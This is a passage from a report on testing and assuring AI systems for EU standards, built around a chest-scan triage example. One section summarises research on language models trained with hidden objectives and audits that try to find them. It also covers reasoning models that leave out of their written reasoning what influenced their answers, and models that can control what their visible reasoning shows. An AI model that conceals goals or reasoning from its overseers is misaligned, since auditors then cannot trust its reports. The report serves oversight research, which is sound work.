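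*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) briefly trains the existing model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it can handle gaps, and then runs the deletion test. The adjusted model differs slightly from the product, but much less than a retrained one would. A laboratory can also repeat the test with two or three ways of filling the gaps, such as grey, a blur and realistic tissue. If the result depends on the filling, it is too weak to rely on.

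Testers can also check whether the explanation depends on the model at all. They replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and run the explanation method again. The shading should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that some widely used methods produced nearly the same picture before and after. Those methods were tracing the edges in the image, which looked convincing because the edges outlined objects.

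That finding is eight years old and concerned particular methods, some of which passed. Later work examined the check itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that it can favour noisy methods, because two noisy pictures rarely resemble each other, and that some similarity should be expected even after randomisation. Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed versions that average out the noise or measure how much more complex the explanation becomes. An assessor can still use the check to reject a method whose output barely changes, but not to rank the methods that pass. Passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since one that produced random shading would also pass.

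Testers can get nearer to proof by building a model whose reasons they know. They could add a small mark to every urgent training scan and to no others, confirm that the resulting model depends on the mark, and see whether the method shades it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran experiments of this kind. The methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, particularly if the planted signal was something like a blurred background, which has no obvious location to shade. That is a problem for the developer in the table, who doesn't yet know what the fault is. Some methods also pointed to a planted signal that the model wasn't using. Tests like these use specially built models, and the product may behave differently.

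### When two methods disagree

Companies can choose among many explanation methods, which often give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners said they mostly settled these conflicts by habit or preference. Since then, researchers have collected faithfulness tests into shared software such as Quantus, so an assessor can use test results to choose between methods.

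Take one flagged scan, divided this time into 20 regions. Methods A and B each list the five regions that mattered most, and they share three. The overlap is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent, or 3 of the 7 regions named by either method, which is 43 percent. Neither figure is informative without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random lists of five from 20 regions would share three or more about 7 percent of the time:

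[C(5,3)×C(15,2) + C(5,4)×C(15,1) + 1] / C(20,5) = 1,126 / 15,504 ≈ 0.07

With only ten regions, two random lists of five would share at least three regions half the time. A standard that required "60 percent agreement" would therefore be strict or trivial depending on how many regions the image was divided into.

Two methods can agree more than chance would predict and still highlight the wrong regions, because methods built on the same mathematics can share a flaw. Disagreement doesn't mean that one method is wrong either, because the two may measure different things. For example, suppose the model flags a scan if it detects either a collapsed lung or a drainage tube, and this scan shows both. Removing only one of them doesn't change the result, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives each an importance of zero. A method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution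 over every order in which the features could be added, gives each a half.

The assessor should go back to the model. Suppose method A's other two regions contain the drainage tube, while method B's contain the heart and a shoulder. The assessor removes each group and reads off the score (the numbers are invented):

| Regions removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Five at random, on average | 0.80 |
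| The three shared regions | 0.62 |
| The shared regions and B's other two | 0.60 |
| The shared regions and A's other two | 0.35 |
| All seven | 0.34 |

The shared regions and A's other two affect the score. B's other two have almost no effect. They aren't a backup for A's regions either. If they were, removing them along with the rest would have lowered the score well below 0.35. On this scan, the assessor can conclude that the model used the tube and that B's list left it out. One scan is not enough to reject B, so the next step is to repeat the comparison on a few hundred scans, chosen before anyone has seen the explanations.

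The assessor should also ask when the company picked its method. If it tried both methods and kept B, hospitals would see shading on the lungs and heart and never learn about the tube. A standard could prevent this by requiring the company to name its method before testing and to report every method it tried.

### Testing usefulness

Only a study with people can show whether an explanation helps them. Testers randomly assign people to work with or without the explanation and compare how often each group is right. The test cases must include some that the system gets wrong, because an explanation that only persuades people will look helpful whenever the system is right. An annex to ISO/IEC's draft of TS 6254 discusses excessive persuasion, along with confirmation bias and information overload.

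In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge the cause. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one, with or without heatmaps of what the model had relied on.

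| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

With the accurate model, adding the explanation was associated with a further gain of 1.5 points, which is smaller than the margins of error of more than 2 points either way. With the biased model, clinicians did far worse than with no AI, and the explanation made no significant difference. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the image that had no bearing on the diagnosis, so clinicians could have used them to spot the problem. A faithful explanation doesn't protect patients if the people reading it don't recognise a bad reason. The participants were hospital generalists in an online study, and radiologists trained to read heatmaps might do better, which is a reason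 to test explanations with their intended users after those users have had their training.

The form of the explanation also matters. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) tested 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, by giving them advice on chest X-rays that was attributed to an AI. Some saw a box around the suspicious area and others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with the box and 85.3 percent with the past cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6 percent of the time with the box and 26.1 percent with the past cases. An average over all cases would hide how poorly they did with wrong advice, so a standard should require separate figures for right and wrong outputs.

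People who understand a model better can still make worse decisions with it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting its output, an ability that ISO/IEC calls simulatability. But they were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to look at. Asking people whether they understand a system, or even checking that they do, is no substitute for measuring their decisions.

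This pattern extends beyond a few designs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so a particular product may still help, but a committee has no grounds for assuming that it will.

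*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily test requirements like these. By looking at the product, an inspector can check that a warning about over-reliance is on the screen, but not that the radiologist remains aware of the problem at three in the morning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, propose that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias. That would keep the test current, though two auditors could interpret "the state of research" differently.

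Cost is a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose that without shading radiologists catch half of the system's mistakes, and the company wants to show that shading raises this to 60 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about this many readings of scans the system got wrong:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5×0.5 + 0.6×0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

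The formula treats the readings as independent, but one radiologist's readings resemble one another, so the real number is higher. If the system is wrong on 5 percent of scans and the test keeps that proportion, each group has to read nearly 7,700 scans. The company can cut the work by enriching the test with scans the system gets wrong, but radiologists who notice that half the flags are wrong will be more suspicious than they would be at work. A reasonable compromise is to use the enriched test before sale and then measure in a few hospitals how often radiologists act on wrong flags.

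### Are models' internals ready for a conformance clause?

The methods so far mostly probe the model from outside. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts and trace how they produce an output. If it worked reliably, an auditor could look for the concept "drainage tube" in the model without waiting for a scan to reveal it.

For small models the answer is already yes. If the chest-scan system were a scoring sheet with six yes-or-no items, a laboratory could give the sheet and some cases to 20 people and check whether their answers matched the system's. A committee could require this test wherever such a model performs well enough, but requiring it of models that read pixels would ban most of the products on sale.

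The case for going further rests on some successes with large models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. Researchers have also begun to build shared tests, such as *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which scores methods on how well they locate the parts of a model that cause a behaviour. A clause in a standard could encourage this work, as standards have done in other fields, and an auditor can check whether a provider has granted access to a model's internals.

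The case against these methods is that they work only some of the time and nobody can yet say when. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that tracing a model's computations gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same month, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, then the leading tool for finding concepts in a model, did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. *MIB* found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than raw neurons for locating concepts. The three teams' success is also less clear than it sounds, because some of their evidence came from the training data.

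*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of interpretability as an auditing method. The researchers planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and had an automated investigator look for them with different tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the models varied questions. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't make the investigator more successful.

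On this evidence, a clause such as "the provider shall show by inspecting the model that it has no harmful objective" would be premature. An inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence unless someone knows how often such inspections miss real problems, and the studies with planted behaviours cover only the behaviours researchers thought to plant.

A narrower use of interpretability seems ready for standards. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as a request for help with a weapon. A laboratory can measure its misses and false alarms on labelled examples, just as it would for the chest-scan system, without anyone having to agree on what the model's internal features mean. Used this way, the probe explains nothing, but standards can already cover detectors.

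### Visible reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not describe what caused the answer, though it reads like an explanation and an auditor might record it as one. Suppose a hospital replaces the flagging system with a model that writes, "The left lung edge is visible, so this scan is urgent." The model may have flagged the scan because of the lung edge, or because the referral contained the word "emergency".

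Testers can check whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models exam questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned it in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are old now, and the rates don't carry over to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on any model whose reasoning people can read.

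The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows, which makes that reasoning less dependable as evidence. Under a standard, investigators should therefore take it seriously when the reasoning shows that a model ignored an instruction, but treat the absence of anything alarming as only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Requiring the reasoning to look good could make matters worse, since developers might train models to write acceptable reasoning without changing what the models do.

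### Clauses for today, and clauses that have to wait

A standard for the chest-scan system could contain the following text now. The numbers are illustrative:

> The provider shall state, for each explanation, who it is for, which decision it supports and whether it is a rationale or a justification. The provider shall name the explanation method before testing and report the results of every method it tried. For each rationale, the laboratory shall test 200 randomly chosen flagged scans. On at least 180, removing the ten squares that the explanation ranks highest shall lower the score more than the average of 100 random removals of ten squares, under both of two stated methods for filling the gaps. The laboratory shall also replace the model's parameters with random numbers and reject any explanation method whose output stays substantially the same on a stated measure of similarity. The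 provider shall compare radiologists randomly assigned to work with or without the explanation, and report their decisions separately for correct and incorrect outputs. The study shall show, with 95 percent confidence, that the explanation raises the share of incorrect outputs they accept by no more than 10 percentage points.

The last requirement is modest because it only rules out explanations that do great harm. If the explanation has no effect and radiologists accept half of the incorrect outputs, the study needs at least 310 readings of incorrect outputs in each group for an 80 percent chance of passing. A committee could require a benefit instead, but many products might fail, and the provider could then drop the explanation. That would be a loss if someone else needed it, and the auditor could still use an explanation that did not help the radiologist.

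Standards can also set requirements for the interface. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that operators be able to inspect the main variables behind an output, override it and record their decision. An inspector can check all three capabilities in an afternoon, but the checks show only that an operator could intervene.

Other clauses sound just as reasonable but have no adequate test behind them.

| Clause | What is missing |
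|---|---|
| The explanation shall give the true reason for every output. | A record of the true reason to compare it with, except in very simple models or ones with planted features |
| The provider shall show that the model contains no hidden objective. | A known miss rate for the search, on objectives that nobody planted |
| The model's written reasoning shall be complete. | A way to find omissions other than the ones testers set up |
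| The explanation shall be understandable. | A named user, a task and a pass mark |

A committee could fix the last of these in a meeting. The other three need research, and until that research is done they belong in a Technical Report, because nobody can claim conformity with one.

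## Assurance: assembling evidence and having it checked

The chest-scan company may now have a laboratory report on missed scans, a risk management file, the results of attack tests and a study of radiologists. A hospital that wants to buy the product can't repeat all this work, so it has to judge whether the results support the company's claims and how far to trust the people who checked them.

### The evidence file

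An evidence file is the collection of records behind a claim. For the miss-rate test, it should contain a plan dated before the test, the product's version and settings, a description of how the laboratory chose and labelled the scans, and the result. It should also show who paid for the test and include every failed attempt. Failed attempts are the easiest to leave out, because nothing else in the file refers to them. A company could run five tests and file only the best result without making a false statement.

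The AI Act calls its version of this file technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, requires the provider to keep "comprehensive, detailed, technical and specific information" on each system for auditors, notified bodies and authorities. Buyers are not on that list, so the hospital receives the instructions for use and would have to ask for the rest in its contract.

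Even a complete file can run to thousands of pages without showing which of them support which claim. An assurance case adds the argument that links the evidence to the claims. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the general standard on assurance cases, sets out their parts: a claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them, and the assumptions behind that reasoning.

### A short case for the chest-scan system

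The case below covers one hazard from the safety example, an urgent scan that the system misses. The provider's limit was 0.3 serious harms per hospital per year. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a hospital with up to 1,200 urgent scans a year, version 3.2 with the two-hour rule switched on causes no more than 0.3 serious harms a year through missed urgent scans. |
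| Sub-claim 1 | The system misses no more than 2.5 percent of urgent scans. |
| Evidence for 1 | An independent laboratory ran the system on 2,000 urgent scans, and it missed 36 (1.8 percent). With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below about 2.4 percent. |
| Sub-claim 2 | No more than 10 percent of the patients it misses wait dangerously long. |
| Evidence for 2 | In a year-long trial at 20 hospitals, 35 of 480 missed patients (7.3 percent) waited too long. With 95 percent confidence, the true share is below about 9.6 percent. |
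| Assumption | One in ten patients who wait dangerously long suffers serious harm. |
| Objection | All 20 hospitals had a radiologist on duty at night. Elsewhere, a scan can reach the top of the queue and stay unread until morning. |
| Answer | The company limits the claim to hospitals with a radiologist on duty at all hours. |
| What would defeat the claim | Logs from such hospitals show that more than about 14 percent of missed patients wait too long. At the measured miss rate, that would put the estimated harm above the limit. |

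Putting the cautious figures together gives:

1,200 × 0.024 × 0.096 × 0.10 ≈ 0.28 serious harms a year

This is below the limit, but the company can be less confident of that than the table might suggest. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 90 percent confident that both hold. The smaller test in the safety example could not have supported the first sub-claim.

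The arithmetic is easy to check. An assessor should spend more time on the assumption that one delayed patient in ten suffers serious harm, because if the true figure is one in eight, the cautious estimate rises to 0.35 and the case fails. The one-in-ten figure would come from studies of delayed patients in general, and the patients this system misses may be unusual. They might have faint signs of disease and be less ill than average, or have complicated scans and be sicker.

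The objection led the company to narrow its claim, which improved the case but also lost the company some customers. The risk of losing customers is one reason companies don't look very hard for objections.

### Selective evidence and confirmation bias

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open.

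Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, blames confirmation bias for failures like this. Even honest people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop when they have enough. The chest-scan company's 20 trial hospitals might all have had night radiologists because well-staffed hospitals are more likely to volunteer for trials.

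Leveson's remedy is to ask analysts how the system could cause harm, instead of asking them to show that it won't. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) would have whoever writes the case look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be false, and record in the case how they dealt with each. This helps only if the defeaters are serious. A company can easily write ten weak objections and answer them all, so someone outside the product team should write the defeaters, preferably someone whose pay doesn't depend on the sale.

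Selective evidence needs a different remedy, which is for the company to register each test with the laboratory or certifier before running it. An outsider can then compare the list of planned tests with the results in the file.

Some researchers have tried to calculate an overall level of confidence for a whole assurance case. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined a dozen such techniques and found examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. The 90 percent figure in the chest-scan case allows only for chance variation in the two samples. It doesn't include the probability that the trial hospitals were atypical, which no formula can supply.

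There is little direct evidence that writing an assurance case makes a product safer. The modest advantage of an assurance case over a collection of test reports is that a critic can point to the step in the argument that fails, and the company then has to answer the criticism or withdraw the claim.

### What EN 18286 requires

An assurance case describes a product at one moment. A quality management system is supposed to keep the evidence accurate as the staff, suppliers and software change. In EN 18286, quality means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ordinary quality management it includes what customers expect. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this definition surprises many people who don't know regulatory quality systems.

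Under the enquiry draft, the provider first works out which legal requirements apply to its systems, then turns them into product requirements that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. The chest-scan company must therefore decide which results are acceptable before it runs a test, but it still sets the limit itself, as it does under the risk management draft.

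Top management must make one specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. The provider remains responsible for work it outsources, and must set criteria for choosing suppliers and check what they deliver. It must also monitor products after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, within 10 days if someone has died and within 15 days in most other cases. It may send an incomplete report first.

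Some duties in the draft are weaker. The provider "should consider" consulting people whose rights the system could affect, and a confidential channel for staff to raise concerns is optional. Regular reviews of the system "should" include the results of internal audits, but the draft, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, has no separate clause requiring such audits.

Following a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the provisions listed in its Annex ZA, a table that matches clauses of the standard to the law. The draft's table has these entries:

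| Provision of the AI Act | Subject | Entry in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | Drawing up technical documentation before sale and keeping it up to date | Covered |
| Article 17(1) | The elements of a quality management system | Covered, but risk management only if the provider's risk system complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2) | Adapting the system to the provider's size | Not covered |
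| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Covered |

The presumption covers only the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the documentation to exist and be current. The second sentence specifies what the documentation must contain and requires it to demonstrate compliance. A provider can therefore benefit from the presumption and still face a dispute about whether its documentation is adequate.

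JTC 21 revised the text after the failed enquiry, so companies should use the clause numbers and the table in the published edition. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists much the same subjects for that edition, including suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything," because the table does not cover the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Until the Official Journal cites standards for those, the provider has to choose its own measures, justify them and supply objective evidence that each requirement is met.

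### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act. One difference between 42001 and EN 18286 is who decides what applies. Under 42001, an organisation compares its controls with a reference list and can leave some out if it justifies the omission. According to Smith, a harmonised standard can't give the provider that kind of discretion.

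A 42001 certificate is still useful to a hospital, since a company that keeps no records of complaints is unlikely to notice when its product gets worse. But the certificate covers how the company is managed and doesn't show that the product is safe. A certificate for EN 18286 wouldn't show that either, although that standard ties the organisation's processes more closely to evidence on each product.

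Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, had an approved quality system while it was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that approved the system, visited the company's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty to examine the implants or make unannounced visits, although it had to act on signs that a device might not comply. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least every five years.

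An easier way for an AI company to deceive an auditor would be to demonstrate one version and sell another. The obvious precaution is for the assessor to test the version running in a randomly chosen hospital.

BSI (2026), which sells certification, describes EN 18286 certification as "one potential avenue" to presumed conformity. The certificate isn't legally required, because the presumption comes from following the cited standard, which a provider can do without being certified. An outside audit may still help convince an authority that the provider follows the standard.

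### Logs as evidence

The defeat condition in the chest-scan case depends on logs, the records a system makes automatically while it runs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events throughout their lifetime. Two documents are meant to explain how. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical foundation and the European draft prEN 18229-1 as its connection to the Act. The European draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date.

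prEN 18229-1 sets a practical test of whether the logs are good enough. An authority or the provider should be able to reconstruct from them how the system was working, and to verify that it was the version the provider had put on the market and that the hospital was using it for its intended purpose. For each chest scan, that would mean recording at least the arrival time, the software version, the score, the flagging threshold and the mark. To support sub-claim 2, the log would also need the time at which a radiologist opened the scan, which may come from the hospital's queue software.

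The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. This matters for the two-hour rule because, if the timer fails and a scan stays where it is, a log that records only movements in the queue will contain nothing unusual.

ISO/IEC 24970 has more detail on errors. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that under the standard's December 2025 draft, logs should capture the severity of an error, any retries, the fallback the system used and whether it notified anyone. Human interventions, such as a radiologist overriding a flag, can also trigger logging.

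How long the provider must keep logs depends partly on the kind of harm. The AI Act sets a general minimum of six months. Under prEN 18229-1, the provider checks whether any hazardous situation it has identified could cause irreversible harm. If so, it must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Suppose a patient whose scan waited too long develops permanent lung damage, which a doctor recognises only nine months later. If the provider had kept the logs for only six months, nobody could tell whether the model had missed the scan, the timer had failed or the radiologist had ignored a correct flag. If the delay had caused only a few hours of pain, the patient would probably have complained within weeks, and six months might be enough.

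The provider can't know in advance when each patient's harm will come to light, so it will have to turn this rule into a fixed period, perhaps using medical data on how late such damage usually appears. At 2 kilobytes an entry, the log of a hospital's 24,000 scans a year takes up only 48 megabytes. Copies of the scans, at 20 megabytes each, would take up 480 gigabytes and expose far more about the patients, so the log should point to the hospital's archive instead. Privacy is a stronger reason than storage space to delete logs, and VDE notes that only those needed for legal or regulatory purposes should stay in long-term storage.

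### Who checks the checkers

A hospital that relies on a certificate also relies on the certifier. Accreditation is meant to justify that trust. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which assesses certifiers and laboratories. Accreditation bodies from other countries review its work. Certifiers, laboratories and accreditation bodies each have their own standard to meet.

| Checker | What it examines | Standard for the checker |
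|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier | An organisation's processes | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus 42006 for AI |
| Product certifier | A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Test laboratory | A particular version or sample | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Accreditation body | All of the above | ISO/IEC 17011 |

ISO/IEC published 42006 in July 2025. It adds requirements for bodies that certify against 42001, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. Certifiers were already issuing 42001 certificates by then. Schellman, an American firm, certified Anthropic's management system in January 2025. These early certificates still have some value because the general rules for certifiers already applied, but a buyer should ask whether the certifier has since moved to 42006.

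Accreditation, like a certificate, has a limited scope. An auditor with the skills 42006 requires can judge whether a company reviews its test results. But it takes a statistician to judge whether 36 misses in 2,000 scans support a claimed miss rate of 2.5 percent, and a radiologist to judge whether the scans were labelled correctly.

Two drafts cover how to organise the assessment of AI systems. JTC 21's prEN 18285 is meant to provide a conformity assessment framework for the AI Act. An annex to the enquiry draft of EN 18286 says that assessors would use the quality system's documents as evidence and check whether the processes work in practice. (The annex gives the framework the number of the dataset standard.) ISO/IEC 42007 is guidance for people who design certification schemes, which set out what to assess, against which requirements, by which methods and how often. Both drafts could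 make certificates easier to compare, which is hard now because "certified AI" can refer to an afternoon's interview or a year of testing. Neither would settle how many urgent scans a product may miss.

### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

The AI Act has two main routes for assessing conformity. Most high-risk systems outside regulated products can use Annex VI, under which the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body checks them instead, and Smith describes this as the procedure for biometric identification. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law. For those, BSI lists an assessment of the AI quality system, a review of the technical documentation, and verification of models and datasets.

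| | Self-assessment | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time and testing | The same, plus fees and waiting time |
| Independence | None, though a separate internal team can help | Better, but the provider usually chooses and pays the assessor |
| Access to the model | Complete, if management allows it | Whatever the contract or the law secures |

The verification fee may be the smallest part of the cost. In 2021 the Commission's impact assessment put verification at €3,000 to €7,500 per high-risk system. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which a provider has to pay whoever does the checking. The verification estimate can't have included much testing. A random sample needs about 40,000 scans to include 2,000 urgent ones, and having two radiologists label every scan would cost €400,000 at an invented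 price of €5 a reading. An assessor paid €3,000 to €7,500 will read the provider's test report rather than repeat the test.

Assessors may report too favourably when the companies they assess choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered most, and factory emissions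 are easier to remeasure than AI systems. Still, it is stronger evidence than most arguments about auditor independence rely on, and a certification scheme for AI could copy the arrangement.

An independent assessor is less useful without enough access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending a model questions and reading its answers isn't enough. Access to the model's parameters lets auditors run stronger attacks and look for problems inside it, and access to the development records lets them see what the company tested and what it left out. For the chest-scan system, the records may be more useful than the parameters because they would show whether any test scans had also been used in training. Companies worry that this access could leak trade secrets, but assessors can work on the company's premises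 or through a secure connection.

The company could also combine these options. It could run the robustness and attack tests itself, have an independent laboratory repeat the miss-rate test, and let an assessor reproduce a few of the other results without telling the company in advance which ones.

### What audits have achieved so far

New York City has the best-studied audit rule for AI. Since 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish an independent audit for bias. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers can decide for themselves that it doesn't cover their tools, and outsiders can't tell which of them were right. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits and found that auditors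 struggled to get the data they needed.

Official oversight did no better. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. The difference suggests that the checker's skill and effort can matter as much as the rule.

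A shortage of assessors delayed the certification of medical devices in the EU. After the EU tightened its rules, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications by October 2022, but the notified bodies that assess devices had issued about 2,000 certificates. The EU extended the deadlines the following year, partly because of this backlog. AI assessors need to understand both machine learning and the sector, and AI companies compete for the same people and generally pay more. If the chest-scan company has to wait a year for an assessor, it must either keep selling an old model or have the assessor examine one it has already replaced.

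Proficiency tests could show whether AI assessors are competent, which a count of auditors wouldn't. Laboratories already take such tests, in which each receives an identical sample and an organiser compares the results. An accreditation body could send ten AI assessors the same evidence file with six planted faults, such as training scans in the test set or an unreported failed attempt. If most of them found only two, buyers would know that a clean report is weak evidence that a file has no faults.

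### When an update needs a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example. A routine security update to the operating system presumably wouldn't count unless it affected compliance, but the provider has to check.

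The recital also provides that, when a system continues to learn, changes to its algorithm and performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 describes how to document a plan for such changes: the expected changes, the data and test methods, the limits for accepting the results, and the risks. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices.

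| Change to the chest-scan system | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| New colours on the screen | Record the change and check that radiologists can still see the flags |
| A new flagging threshold within a range that the assessor approved | Run the planned test and release the update if it passes |
| Retraining on scans from a new scanner, following an approved plan | The same |
| Retraining without a plan | Review the effects and get a new assessment if compliance is affected |
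| Use on children | New assessment, because the intended purpose has changed |

An update can require new tests without requiring a new conformity assessment. Under the enquiry draft, the provider must validate even a minor modification before releasing it. For most updates, the provider will run the tests and file the results without involving a notified body.

The harm from small updates can add up. Suppose the plan allows each update to raise the miss rate by up to 0.3 percentage points over the previous version. Five updates could then take the system from 1.8 to 3.3 percent, past the 2.5 percent limit in the assurance case, without breaking the plan's rule. The draft mentions the cumulative effect of planned changes only as something the documentation "can" include. The plan should therefore compare every update with the version the assessor examined and with the original limit.

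If the company builds on another firm's model, the draft requires it to keep that model under the control of its quality system. The company therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of changes. It could also run a few hundred reference scans through the system every night and compare the scores with those from the assessed version.

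## Getting a standard used: law, purchasing and market pressure

A company can ignore most published standards without breaking any law. The chest-scan company will follow one if it expects something in return, such as fewer questions from regulators, a hospital contract, an insurance policy or a better defence in court. Most of these incentives are too new in AI for anyone to have measured their effects, so the best evidence comes from older standards on quality and the environment.

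### How the Commission decides whether to cite a standard

The strongest incentive to use a standard in the EU is the presumption of conformity, which a standard gets only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. For many laws the Commission relies on HAS consultants to check drafts, but for the AI Act it chose to use its own staff. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission listed seven officials who follow JTC 21's work as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit responsible for compliance with the Act. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials, including some from its research service, reviewed all the drafts then in progress.

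The European Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, but it can't rewrite the technical content. If a robustness standard contained a weak attack test, the Commission could send the standard back but couldn't insert a stronger test.

The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions. In January 2025 it cited three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, but withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users go without a password. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A company that has built its product around a standard could later lose the presumption.

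### What the presumption protects against

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the authorities, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* grants it only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The text also refers to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which sets requirements for the system itself, while the duty to run a quality management system is in Section 3. On a literal reading, most of EN 18286 therefore falls outside the presumption. An amendment reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) refers to a presumption for both sections, and the Commission has cited the standard, so authorities will probably accept it, but the point is not settled.

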